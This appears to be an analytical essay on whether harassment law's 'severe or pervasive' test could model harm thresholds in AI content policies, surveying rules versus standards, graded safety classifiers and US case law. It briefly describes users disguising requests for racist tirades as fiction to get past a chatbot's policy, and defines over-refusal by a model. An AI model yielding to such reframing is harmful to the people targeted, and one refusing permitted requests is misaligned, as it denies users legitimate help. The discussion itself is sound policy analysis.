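# Harassment law's "severe or pervasive" test as a model for harm thresholds in AI content policies

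## Category lists, graded standards and harm thresholds

In United States employment law, harassment becomes unlawful once it is "severe or pervasive", meaning serious or frequent enough to change the conditions of the victim's work. Federal courts developed this test under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. They use it for harassment that makes a workplace abusive, known as a hostile environment, and not for demands for sex in return for a benefit. Judges and juries weigh all the facts together, with no single fact decisive, rather than checking a remark against a list of forbidden ones. Lawyers call this looking at the totality of the circumstances. Judges and juries then ask whether a reasonable person would find the environment hostile or abusive.

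People ask chatbots for insults, erotic scenes, jokes about ethnic groups and messages to send to former partners, and AI developers have to decide which of these their models will write. Developers usually start with named categories of prohibited content. Whether the courts' "severe or pervasive" test could replace or supplement these lists depends on older legal ideas, chiefly the difference between a rule and a standard.

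### What an AI content policy is and where it acts

An AI content policy states in writing what a developer's model may produce or help with. Developers apply these policies in training, in their terms of use, and in filters around the model.

OpenAI's training document is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Its subjects include conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for tone and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). The Model Spec is a target that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems towards, so a model's behaviour can differ from it. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), developers generally have people or other models judge a model's outputs against the written specification, then refine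 the model step by step so that its outputs fit the specification better.

Usage rules instead apply to people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Of the 30 policies, 26 restricted harassment or abuse. The policies varied widely in detail. Anthropic's named 69 prohibited uses, while that of Writer, a smaller company, named 14. A developer can punish a breach by limiting how many queries a user can send or by closing the account.

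Klyman separates usage policies from policies on the model's own behaviour, and the two do not match exactly. Many developers train their models to be polite, but their terms let users generate impolite text. Usage policies also depend on context. A user who asks a model to write abuse breaks the typical policy, but one who pastes in the same abuse and asks whether it is toxic does not.

The filters are classifiers, which are models that label or score content against a policy, often by checking another model's inputs or outputs. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, Llama Guard labels both prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and names the category that unsafe text violates.

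A category list is a policy that names prohibited kinds of content, and a moderator applying it decides only whether an item falls under one of them. Facebook's hate-speech policy works this way, though it governs people's posts rather than AI output. *HateModerate* (2023), a test of hate-speech detectors, breaks that policy into numbered items, one of which covers attacks on a person's or group's intellectual capacity, with "dumb, stupid, idiots" as examples. Suppose someone posts that the followers of a certain religion are idiots. The post attacks a group's intelligence, so the moderator removes it. The result is the same whether the author wrote it once or every day for a year, whether anyone from the group saw it, and whether the author had any power over them. Now suppose a manager sends a junior colleague forty courteous messages about her clothes. None of them fits the item, and a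 moderator who reviews them one at a time may find nothing to remove.

### Rules and standards

Legal theory distinguishes rules from standards. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, a study of hate-speech moderation at Facebook, start from the idea that a legal directive has a trigger and a response. A rule specifies its trigger in advance. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles an hour" is a rule, and a police officer with a radar gun can apply it without deciding what speed is safe. A standard leaves the decision to judgement on the facts. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and whoever applies it must consider things like rain, traffic and a nearby school. Real laws mix the two, so Keydar and colleagues treat them as the ends of a continuum.

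The conventional advice, summarised in Parchomovsky and Stein's *Catalogs* (2015), is to write rules for frequent conduct that a drafter can define precisely, and standards for varied conduct in which many factors matter at once. This advice is hard to apply to abusive language, which occurs constantly but whose meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

Rules and standards differ largely in when their content is decided. The drafter of a rule decides it before anyone acts, while much of a standard's content is decided afterwards, as when a judge finds that a particular driver was going too fast for the road. The legislature therefore keeps more of the power under rules, while courts and officials gain a good part of it under standards. In the AI case, the people who write the policy correspond to the legislature, and whatever applies it, often a model, corresponds to the judge. The correspondence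 is loose in one respect, because a court judges past conduct, whereas a chatbot has to judge a request before the text exists and before anyone has reacted to it.

A rule fixed in advance will also fail to serve its purpose in some cases. It is over-inclusive when it catches harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it lets harmful conduct through. Word filters, the oldest kind of automated moderation, make both mistakes. Keydar and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks an insult for transgender people and also removes posts by car mechanics, who use the same word as an ordinary term. The same filter misses deliberately misspelled obscenities. A standard can avoid both mistakes if whoever applies it judges well.

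Over-inclusion is easy to confuse with over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a request that its policy, properly applied, would allow. If a model declines to quote a slur for a historian because its policy bans every use of slurs, the policy is over-inclusive. If the policy allows quotation and the model still declines, the model is over-refusing. Rewriting the policy fixes an over-inclusive rule but may not stop a model from over-refusing.

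Predictability usually counts in favour of rules: a driver can check a speedometer to see whether they are within the speed limit. Justice Antonin Scalia, whom Keydar and colleagues quote, valued predictability so highly that he thought even a bad rule was sometimes better than none. But when a boundary is precise, people also know how close to it they may go. Some writers therefore regard the vagueness of standards as useful, since people who are unsure where the line is keep away from it. When the standard governs speech, this caution also leads people to leave some lawful things unsaid.

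The standard economic treatment is Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must work out the answers beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for a person deciding how to act and for the official who later judges the act. One can write the comparison as an inequality. Let a rule cost *R* to draft and *r* to apply each time, and let a standard cost *S* to draft and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *s* greater than *r*. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

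*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

If the rule costs $100,000 more to draft than the standard and saves a dollar a case, it pays for itself after 100,000 cases, which a large chatbot service reaches quickly. (The figures are invented.) The saving per case depends on who applies the policy. A human moderator needs longer to weigh a situation than to spot a word, while a language model may need only slightly more computation. If the saving falls to a tenth of a cent, the rule takes 100 million cases to pay for itself. Cheap machine judgement thus weakens the enforcer's case for rules. It helps users much less, because they still have to guess how the standard will be applied.

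Kaplow argues that people who can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are about to do are more likely to act as the law intends than people facing a standard whose content is settled only later. He also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, so both rules and standards can be simple or complex. A policy that lists twenty factors for a model to consider is still a standard if the model has to decide what those factors imply together.

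Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, focused on what the decision-maker does with the facts. Under a rule, the decision-maker sorts them into categories ("Categorization is taxonomic", as quoted by Keydar and colleagues), and each side in a lawsuit tries to describe the facts so that they fall into the category it prefers. Under a standard, the decision-maker weighs competing interests in light of the law's purpose. People arguing with a chatbot also try to get their requests into a favourable category. A user who wants a racist tirade says that it is dialogue for a novel, because the policy is more lenient towards fiction. Someone applying a standard would consider the novel too, but would also ask how much of the tirade the scene needs and what other effects the text could have outside the conversation.

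Balancing normally requires a decision-maker to give fuller reasons than sorting cases into categories, where naming the category is enough. But balancing also leaves more room for bias, because sympathy or politics can influence the result without anyone noticing. Supporters of rules say that equal treatment requires the same test for everyone, while supporters of standards answer that applying the same test to unlike cases is also unfair. How far judges and lay people agree when they apply a standard is an empirical question, and the answer matters a great deal to whether AI developers should want one.

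### The idea of a harm threshold

A harm threshold is the point on a scale of seriousness at which a law or policy starts to prohibit conduct or content. Thresholds are often standards, but they can also be rules. The 50-mile-an-hour speed limit is a threshold because speed comes in degrees, and a rule because the number is fixed. "Severe or pervasive" is a threshold and a standard, because it sets no number and courts must judge where each case falls. A pure category list has no scale of seriousness, so a mild example of a listed category counts as much as a vicious one.

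Many AI classifiers already grade content on a scale. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety grades text from 0 to 7 in each category, according to *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026). The policy for Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, has three levels. "Unsafe" content is harmful in most settings, "safe" content is harmless in most, and "controversial" content may be harmful or harmless depending on the context or application. Deployers can set the threshold by choosing which levels to enforce, based on their tolerance for risk, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). For example, a children's tutoring service might block "controversial" content, while a tool for crime novelists might allow it.

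Where a policy sets its threshold matters as much as whether it grades harm on a scale. One measurement in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* reduces the Azure grades to yes or no by counting everything above zero as harmful. That is a sensible way to score a grader, but a policy with the same cutoff would work like a category list, because it would treat every grade above zero alike.

A policy can also set a threshold within each category. In the policy used in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of models as safety evaluators, neutral information about sex is low severity, content meant to arouse is high severity, and only high-severity content counts as unsafe. The policy has no low level for the sexual exploitation of children. In effect, that category is a fixed limit, a prohibition that applies in every context and is never weighed against other considerations.

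OpenAI's moderation tool gives text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories and flags text that crosses a threshold, which OpenAI does not disclose. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the highest of the 13 scores to measure how harmful a response is. This measure can capture something like severity, but it has no counterpart to pervasiveness. A response that scores 0.4 for each of harassment, hate and violence gets 0.4 overall, the same as a response that scores 0.4 for harassment alone. Because the measure takes one response at a time, a long run of mildly nasty replies never adds up to a higher score. A score may also reflect the classifier's confidence that text belongs in a category, which is different from how bad the text is. For example, "You are a bit of an idiot" is clearly an insult, but a mild one.

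### Why harassment law, and who has proposed it

Harassment law is a candidate model because, like a content policy, it has to decide which offensive speech to prohibit. Much of the conduct it regulates is speech, such as slurs, sexual remarks, jokes, messages and pictures on a wall, but many crude or hurtful remarks fall below its threshold. Courts have applied that threshold in a large body of published decisions, considering factors such as how often the conduct occurred and how serious it was. A developer who wanted a graded standard for abusive content would find in those decisions a vocabulary for degree, repetition and point of view, and a record of how the standard has worked and failed when many different people applied it.

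No scholar or developer appears to have expressly proposed "severe or pervasive" as a model for harm thresholds in AI content policies. Kolt and colleagues come closest. They argue that developers should draw on law's content, so that models comply with legal rules; its methods of interpretation, so that models reason better about vague instructions; and its structures, such as the duties an agent owes to the person who appoints it. They point out that law has balancing tests for conflicts between values, while AI specifications often give little guidance on such conflicts. They also note that some classifiers, including Llama Guard, already use categories rooted in legal ones such as defamation and violent crime. But their proposal is general, and their three worked cases concern copyright, privacy and financial errands.

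Two other works are closely related. In *Sexual Harassment 2.0*, Franks (2012) proposed extending harassment law beyond the workplace and the school by making website operators liable for online harassment. Franks expected that operators would then police it themselves, as employers do. The proposal does not address what test an AI model should apply to its own output. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama had language models repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced some subtle patterns in lay judgement that contradict the textbooks, and the paper suggests that courts might consult such results as they would a dictionary. The three studies did not cover harassment, but if the finding holds there too, a model could at least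 estimate what a reasonable person would think.

The comparison therefore joins two literatures, one on harassment and the courts and the other on the behaviour and moderation of AI models. Neither was written with the other's problem in mind, and evidence that the test works in court does not yet show that it would work in a chatbot.

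## Severe or pervasive: the courts' test and its variants

Title VII does not contain the words "severe or pervasive". It forbids employers to discriminate in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", and judges had to work out when insults or sexual advances change those terms. Sinegar (2023), in *Severe or Pervasive Meet Petty or Trivial*, recounts that many courts in the 1970s saw a supervisor's unwelcome advances as a personal matter, not discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute against private employers, took the opposite view in 1980, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1986.

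### From Meritor to Harris

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Meritor Savings Bank, FSB v. Vinson* in 1986. Mechelle Vinson had worked for four years under Sidney Taylor, the manager of a bank branch. She testified that he pressed her for sex until she gave in for fear of losing her job, that they had intercourse 40 or 50 times, and that he fondled her in front of colleagues and raped her several times. Taylor denied all of it. The trial judge did not decide who was telling the truth, but ruled that any relationship had been voluntary and unrelated to Vinson's promotions.

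The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. It held that harassment can violate Title VII without causing the victim financial loss, and that the trial judge should have asked whether Taylor's advances were unwelcome, not whether Vinson went along with them. But harassment breaks the law only when it is "sufficiently severe or pervasive" to change the victim's working conditions and make the workplace abusive. An epithet that merely gives offence falls short. The Court took the requirement of changed working conditions from *Henson v. Dundee*, a 1982 decision of a federal appeals court.

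Vinson's allegations would have met almost any threshold, so *Meritor* did little to show where the threshold lay. The regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, soon disagreed. Several held that harassment was unlawful only if it seriously affected the victim's psychological well-being, while the Ninth Circuit refused to require this. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993).

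Teresa Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company in Tennessee from April 1985 to October 1987. The company's president, Charles Hardy, told her in front of other employees, "You're a woman, what do you know", and at least once called her "a dumb ass woman". He suggested that the two of them go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise. He asked women on the staff to take coins from his front trouser pocket and to pick up things he had thrown on the ground. When Harris complained in August 1987, Hardy said he was joking, apologised and promised to stop. A few weeks later, while she was arranging a deal with a customer, he asked her in front of colleagues whether she had promised the man sex. She collected her pay on October 1 and quit.

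The trial court called this "a close case" and ruled for the employer. It accepted that some of the remarks had offended Harris and would offend a reasonable woman in her position. But it followed Sixth Circuit precedent, which focused on psychological well-being, and found that the remarks were not severe enough to seriously damage hers. It also thought they would not have interfered with a reasonable manager's work. The Sixth Circuit affirmed in a brief unpublished decision.

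All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor described the *Meritor* standard as a "middle path" between forbidding everything offensive and requiring a tangible psychological injury. Title VII, she wrote, "comes into play before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown". An abusive workplace can lower people's performance, lead them to quit or hold back their careers without making them ill, and even without these effects it denies them equality at work. She treated the facts of *Meritor* as an especially bad example of harassment, not as the boundary of what the law forbids.

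The Court sent the case back without declaring Harris the winner, because the wrong threshold may have changed the outcome of a close case. Nobody needed to find new facts about Hardy, because the same remarks could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the law required an injured person or an abusive environment.

### What a claimant has to prove

"Severe or pervasive" is one element of a claim among several. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, set out five in *Davis v. Wawa* (2026), a non-binding decision from May 2026 that Pospis Law's *Title VII Hostile Work Environment Sexual Harassment Dismissal Affirmed* (2026) quotes. In a claim of sexual harassment the employee must show that:

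1. the employee suffered intentional discrimination because of sex;
2. the discrimination was severe or pervasive;
3. it harmed the employee;
4. it would have harmed a reasonable person in the same circumstances;
5. the employer is legally responsible for what the harasser did.

Courts use parallel lists for race, religion, age and disability, and the wording varies a little between circuits. An employee can fail on any element. In *Davis v. Wawa* the claim rested on a single incident of touching, and the court upheld summary judgment for the employer. (Summary judgment is a judge's ruling that ends a claim before trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side.)

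The requirement that the conduct be based on a protected trait excludes much cruelty. During oral argument in *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked what would follow if Hardy had been just as scathing to men and had called them "dumb-ass men". Harris's lawyer conceded that she might then have had no claim. Another justice pointed out that some insults change meaning when aimed at men, such as "You're a man, what do you know?"

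The Third Circuit's *Gabriel v. DSM Biomedical, Inc* (2026) applied the same requirement to race. Gersen Gabriel, a black factory manager, said that the company's white head of safety had bullied him. The company's investigation found that the head of safety had been rude and intimidating and had committed a few "micro-aggressions", but found no blatant racial discrimination. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that "Title VII does not ban mere rudeness", and the court upheld summary judgment for the employer, partly because the head of safety was known for being abrasive to everyone.

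The employer's responsibility is separate from how bad the conduct was. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) and a companion case, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense to some claims over a supervisor's harassment. As Sinegar explains, the employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

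### The Harris factors and the two halves of the test

Judges and juries decide whether an environment is hostile or abusive "only by looking at all the circumstances", O'Connor wrote in *Harris*. She named four that may matter:

- how often the discriminatory conduct occurs;
- how severe it is;
- whether it is physically threatening or humiliating, or only an offensive remark;
- whether it unreasonably interferes with the employee's work.

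The list is open-ended. Psychological harm is also relevant, mainly as evidence that the employee really did find the environment abusive.

Hardy's conduct is a useful example because some factors favored Harris and others did not. He made his remarks often, over two and a half years. None was violent, but he made many in front of other staff, which made them more humiliating than they would have been in private. The trial court had found against Harris on interference with her work. Before the Supreme Court's ruling, findings like that were enough to defeat her claim. Afterwards, a judge could count the lack of interference against her and still find that the frequency and humiliation outweighed it.

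The test also has an objective half and a subjective half, and a claimant must satisfy both. A reasonable person would have to find the environment hostile or abusive, and the victim must have found it so too. An employee who feels persecuted because a colleague closes doors loudly fails the objective half. If an employee joins in the crude jokes at work and enjoys them, the subjective half isn't met, even if most people would have found the environment abusive. The Court reasoned that conduct the victim did not perceive as abusive had not altered the conditions of the victim's employment. Courts have argued over whether the reasonable person should share the victim's sex. An AI model deciding whether to write something can usually apply only the objective half, because nobody has read the text yet.

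Several justices doubted whether any of this gave people much guidance. At oral argument, one told Harris's lawyer that the phrase "sufficiently severe to alter the conditions of employment" was circular and "utterly meaningless to me," adding, "I don't care if we did say it." The lawyer replied with more factors, such as who was responsible for the conduct and who else joined in. When the justice asked how many factors it took to alter the conditions of employment, the lawyer did not give a number.

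Justice Scalia, who preferred rules for their predictability, made a similar complaint in his separate opinion in *Harris*. The Court's opinion listed factors without saying how much of each was necessary ("an impossible task", he admitted), and so left the decision to "virtually unguided juries". He acknowledged that negligence is also vague, but people can sue for negligence only after they have suffered harm, whereas in a harassment case the vague word "abusive" also determines whether there has been any legal harm. Scalia considered making interference with work an absolute requirement, which would have given juries and employers more guidance, but he found no basis for this in the statute. He knew of no better test and joined the Court's opinion.

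Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also joined the Court's opinion, but she wanted the inquiry to focus mainly on interference with work. Under her broad definition of interference, an employee had to show only that a reasonable person in her place would have found the job harder to do, even if her own output had not fallen.

### Trading severity against frequency

The "or" in "severe or pervasive" means that one grave act may be enough, while milder acts have to recur. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), the Ninth Circuit said that the more frequent the harassment is, the less severe it has to be.

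A crude formula shows the idea. Suppose that someone could score the severity of an act, *s*, from 0 to 100, and count the number of similar acts in a year, *n*. An environment would then be hostile when

*s* × *n* ≥ 100.

Each act therefore needs a severity of at least 100/*n*. A single act has to score 100, while ten acts need to score only 10 each. Here are three invented cases:

- A supervisor rapes an employee at a conference. The severity is 100 and it happens once, so the product is 100 and the environment is hostile.
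- A supervisor tells the only woman on a team, about once a week, that women cannot handle figures. The severity is 4, but with 50 such remarks in a year the product is 200, well over the threshold.
- A different supervisor makes exactly the same remark three times in a year. The product is 12, and the claim fails.

Courts usually weigh severity and frequency together, so conduct can meet the test if it is fairly bad and fairly frequent, even if it is not extreme in either respect. Read literally, "severe or pervasive" could instead mean two separate cutoffs, with liability for anyone who passes either. Suppose the cutoffs were a severity of 100 or a frequency of 50 acts a year. A colleague who sends an employee a sexually explicit message every month, with a severity of 20, would stay below both, but the same messages score 240 (20 × 12) under the formula.

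The formula sets no minimum severity, so a boss who fails to say good morning on 200 days (severity 0.5) would score as high as a rapist. It also treats each act as equally serious, although repetition can make later ones worse. Hardy's remark about the customer was plainly worse because he made it after Harris had complained and he had promised to stop. The formula also leaves out humiliation and interference with work, unless severity includes them. O'Connor wrote that the test by its nature could not be "mathematically precise".

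Judges' disagreement about the scores is a more serious obstacle. Sinegar opens with *Brooks v. City of San Mateo* (2000). Patricia Brooks was taking emergency calls when a coworker touched her stomach and commented on its softness. After she pushed him away and told him to stop, he boxed her in against the console and forced his hand under her sweater and bra. She took six months off work and saw a psychologist. The Ninth Circuit held that the coworker's conduct was an "entirely isolated incident" and not severe enough. Yet the Third Circuit still uses *Castleberry v. STI Group* (2017) as an example of severe conduct, and in that case a supervisor had used a racial slur once, while threatening to fire employees.

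Part of the difference may be the harasser's power. The man who assaulted Brooks was a coworker, while the supervisor in *Castleberry* was threatening people's jobs. Rank also mattered to the nearly 8,000 federal employees in a 1994 survey that Blair (2013) analysed in *Severe or Pervasive*. They were more likely to regard acts such as suggestive looks, pressure for dates and sexual teasing as harassment when a supervisor was responsible than when a coworker was. But it is hard to believe that rank alone makes a single remark worse than a sexual assault. The two decisions show that courts can apply the same test to the same kind of conduct and reach opposite results.

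### Context and ordinary incivility

The Supreme Court returned to the test twice in 1998. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services*, a man on an oil platform said that his male coworkers had sexually humiliated him and threatened him with rape. The Court held unanimously that Title VII covers harassment by members of the victim's own sex. Employers worried that any horseplay among men would now lead to a lawsuit, and Scalia's opinion for the Court answered with an example. A football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field has not created an abusive environment, but the coach's secretary back at the office could reasonably see the same smack as abuse. The setting and the relationship between the people make the difference.

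Scalia also wrote that requiring severity or pervasiveness keeps Title VII from becoming a "general civility code", a phrase that courts still repeat. In *Faragher* the Court explained in more detail what falls below the threshold. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, had endured unwanted touching and lewd remarks from two supervisors over several years, and the trial court had found this serious enough to meet the test. The justices accepted that finding, but said that simple teasing, offhand comments and isolated incidents, unless extremely serious, do not change the terms of employment.

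Gabriel's claim also failed this test. He cited incidents over 18 months: one awkward meeting, a couple of mistaken accusations that his factory had broken safety rules, some abrasive remarks to other black employees and an extra audit. The Third Circuit did not doubt that the job had made him miserable, but it held that no incident was severe ("not even close") and that together they were too scattered to be pervasive.

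An employer can forbid more than the law does. In the Tenth Circuit's *Russell v. Driscoll* (2025), an Army investigation had concluded that a division chief at a military hospital discriminated against men. She had held separate meetings for men and women, assigned them different books to read, and usually made men book appointments while women could drop in. The investigators wrote that she had "created a hostile work environment" and found that she had breached the Army's equal-opportunity policy. One of the men, Paul Russell, sued and lost. The trial judge noted that the investigators had never assessed whether the conduct was severe or pervasive. The legal threshold is a minimum for compensation, not a standard of good behaviour at work. An AI developer who borrowed it would have to decide whether its model should avoid only what a court would punish or also much of what a decent employer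 would.

### Other thresholds

Legislatures and courts elsewhere have set the line higher or lower than Title VII does, often with small changes of wording.

| Source | Where it applies | Threshold | Can one act be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meritor* and *Harris* (1986, 1993) | US workplaces | Severe **or** pervasive enough to create an environment that the victim and a reasonable person find abusive | Yes, if it is grave |
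| *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999) | US schools and colleges with federal funding, for harassment by fellow students | Severe, pervasive **and** objectively offensive, so that it deprives the victim of access to education | Rarely; courts disagree |
| New York's 2019 amendment | Workplaces in New York State | Inferior terms, conditions or privileges of employment, with a defence for "petty slights or trivial inconveniences" | Yes |
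| California's 2019 statement | Workplaces in California | Still severe or pervasive, but the legislature instructs courts on how to apply it | Yes, enough for a trial if it unreasonably interfered with work or created a hostile environment |
| Equality Act 2010, section 26 | Workplaces, services and education in Great Britain | Unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, with the purpose **or** effect of violating dignity or creating a hostile or offensive environment | Yes |

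In *Davis*, a classmate had groped and propositioned a ten-year-old girl for months while, she said, her school did little. The Supreme Court let her case go ahead under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in federally funded education. It set a high threshold, partly because children still learning how to behave often tease and shove one another, and partly because the suit is against the school for failing to act, not against the harasser. The school must also have known about the harassment and responded with deliberate indifference.

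The weekly remark that women cannot handle figures could well be unlawful at work, because it is pervasive even though no single instance is severe. If one student said the same thing to another every week, the claim would probably fail, because the "and" in the test for schools requires severity as well as frequency. The "and" also complicates claims over a single severe act. In *Davis* the Court thought it unlikely that Congress wanted schools to be liable for a single act by one student, however severe, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether a single sexual assault is enough.

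New York's legislature dropped "severe or pervasive". A claimant there must show that harassment subjected them to inferior terms, conditions or privileges of employment because of a protected trait. The employer then has a defence if a reasonable victim with the same trait would have considered the conduct no more than petty slights or trivial inconveniences. This lowers the threshold and requires the employer to prove that the conduct fell below it, whereas under Title VII the employee must prove that the conduct met it. A federal claim over the supervisor who makes his remark about women only three times a year would very likely fail, but in New York his employer would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable woman would think the remark trivial. Sinegar wants federal courts to adopt New York's standard, mainly so that juries rather than judges decide more of these cases.

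California juries still hear the federal phrase "severe or pervasive", but the state legislature has told courts to apply it differently. It declared that a single incident can be enough to send a case to trial, and it rejected *Brooks* by name. It also adopted Ginsburg's view that the employee need only show that harassment made the job harder, not that productivity fell. An assault like the one on Brooks would therefore probably get a trial under California law.

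The British statute does not require severity or pervasiveness. If someone acts with the purpose of violating another person's dignity, that is harassment even if the attempt fails. If the claim relies on effect, the tribunal considers how the victim perceived the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. These considerations resemble the two halves of the *Harris* test, but a British tribunal does not treat the victim's perception and the reasonableness of the effect as separate requirements in quite the same way, and it can find harassment in a serious one-off remark that most American courts would dismiss. A conjunction, a burden of proof or an instruction about single incidents can change whether a whole class of cases counts as harassment, so an AI policy that adopted "the harassment standard" would mean little until its drafters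 said which one.

### The EEOC's guidance and its withdrawal

American employers also had a modern official explanation of the federal test, but the EEOC rescinded it after less than two years. The agency finalised its *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* in 2024, after nearly a decade of work that included a task force and an earlier draft it never approved. According to *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment* (Paretti, 2026), the 2024 guidance replaced a collection of older guidance and covered newer subjects such as digital harassment.

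Texas and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sued over the document's sections on sexual orientation and gender identity, and in May 2025 a federal court in Texas struck out those sections. The judge held that the agency had wrongly treated an employer's failure to accommodate a transgender employee's bathroom, pronoun and dress preferences as harassment. On January 22, 2026, after the agency's membership changed, the commissioners voted two to one to rescind the whole document.

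The withdrawal did not change the threshold. The guidance had never bound courts, and the EEOC (2026) said that the statutes and the Supreme Court's decisions interpreting them "remain firmly in place". But employers can no longer rely on the guidance to know how the agency would read the law. Unless the agency issues a replacement, they have to work this out from the decisions.

### Muldrow and the argument over "some harm"

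The threshold itself came into question in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a job transfer rather than harassment. A police officer said that her department had transferred her out of a prestigious intelligence unit because she was a woman. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but she lost perks and status. Lower courts ruled against her because the change was not significant enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employee who challenges a transfer must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but that the harm need not be significant.

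Harassment claims depend on the same statutory words. If those words do not require significant harm when an employer transfers someone, it is fair to ask why they require severe or pervasive abuse when a supervisor insults someone.

The Sixth Circuit concluded in *McNeal v. City of Blue Ash, Ohio* (2024) that the change does carry over. Supervisors had disciplined an older police officer for small breaches that his colleagues committed all the time. They audited a full year of his camera footage and assigned him a traffic study that, according to one veteran officer, only an engineer could have completed. One witness described a supervisor giggling before he handed down a suspension. The court said it would in effect ask whether the environment had left the officer "worse off" in the terms or conditions of his job. It decided that a jury could find he was worse off, for instance because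 he had lost the discretion that other officers enjoyed. The claim was for age discrimination, but the court used the same standard as for Title VII.

The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, Kansas and several nearby states, disagreed in Russell's case in November 2025. Its simplest reason was that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, and the Court did not purport to overrule *Harris* in *Muldrow*. It also reasoned that a transfer changes a person's job immediately, whereas a hostile environment usually consists of smaller acts, many of them lawful alone, that change the conditions of work only if they are severe or frequent enough. Without the "severe or pervasive" requirement, the court argued, nothing would distinguish an unlawful environment from an unpleasant one. It also found the Sixth Circuit's question circular, because a legally hostile environment is by definition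 one that has altered the victim's conditions of employment.

The Tenth Circuit has the stronger argument about precedent, since lower courts must follow *Harris* until the Supreme Court says otherwise. Its charge of circularity is weaker, because working conditions can get slightly or much worse, and the Sixth Circuit was specifying how much worse they must get.

The circuits have not reached a consensus since. *How does Muldrow affect discriminatory hostile work environment claims?* (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, March 2026) reports that the Fourth and Fifth Circuits had kept the old threshold in unpublished decisions, and that the Second Circuit had called the effect of *Muldrow* "still unclear". In August 2026 the Third Circuit sided with the Tenth in a binding opinion, saying that *Muldrow* "did not silently gut" the high thresholds for hostile environments. An employee in Detroit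 may therefore face a lower threshold than one in Philadelphia under the same federal statute.

It is less clear how much lower the threshold is. Trial courts in the Sixth Circuit still weigh all the circumstances and use the *Harris* factors. One in Ohio did so in September 2025, although it described the threshold as lower. Another in Michigan said an employee does not have to allege "any particular level of egregious mistreatment". The lower threshold should matter most in close cases such as McNeal's, where a judge might otherwise have ended the claim before a jury heard it.

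In the Sixth Circuit's *Kellar v. Yunion, Inc* (2025), LaNetra Kellar, a case manager at a Detroit charity, said that her employer had harassed her because of a disability. Among other things, it had refused to pay her mileage, delivered payslips late and cut her hours, and her director had accidentally texted her about firing her. The court applied its easier test, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofit Worker Disability Harassment Suit Fails New Harm Test* (2025), but still ruled for the employer because she had too little evidence of harm or of harassment based on her disability.

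## Harm, offence and equal standing: what the threshold measures

The Sixth and Tenth Circuits disagree about how much worse a workplace must get before it becomes unlawful, but a threshold also has to specify what kind of harm it measures. A workplace can get worse for an employee in three ways: she can lose something she needs, such as her health or salary; she can feel disgusted or humiliated there; or her colleagues can treat her as a lower class of worker. These usually happen together, so courts can decide most cases without separating them. A developer who wanted a model to grade content would have to specify which one to grade, because the three sometimes lead to different grades.

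### Harm as a setback to interests

John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote four volumes on what this would mean for the criminal law, beginning with a definition of harm. *Harm to Self* (Feinberg 1986), the third volume, explains that a harm is a setback to a person's interests that also violates that person's rights. A boxer who loses a fight he agreed to is not harmed, because the loss sets back his interests without violating his rights. If a friend breaks a promise to him and by luck leaves him richer, he is wronged but not harmed, because his interests are not set back.

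Before *Harris*, some circuits required serious psychological injury, which is a narrow kind of harm. Interference with work is a broader measure of harm. A harm test has a practical advantage because harm often leaves evidence, such as medical records and resignation letters. But harm can come late, and it depends on how tough the victim is. If a supervisor insults two employees in exactly the same way, and one falls ill while the other endures it and keeps up her output, he has harmed them very unequally.

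### Offence and how to weigh it

In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg departed from Mill by accepting offence, as well as harm, as a reason for prohibition. His offence principle holds that the need to prevent serious offence is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, though other reasons may outweigh it. By offence he meant disliked mental states that fall short of harm, such as disgust, shock and embarrassment. He asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. Nobody on the bus is injured, but as Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Feinberg thought such conduct takes over people's attention and so restricts their freedom, much as a piercing noise from next door does.

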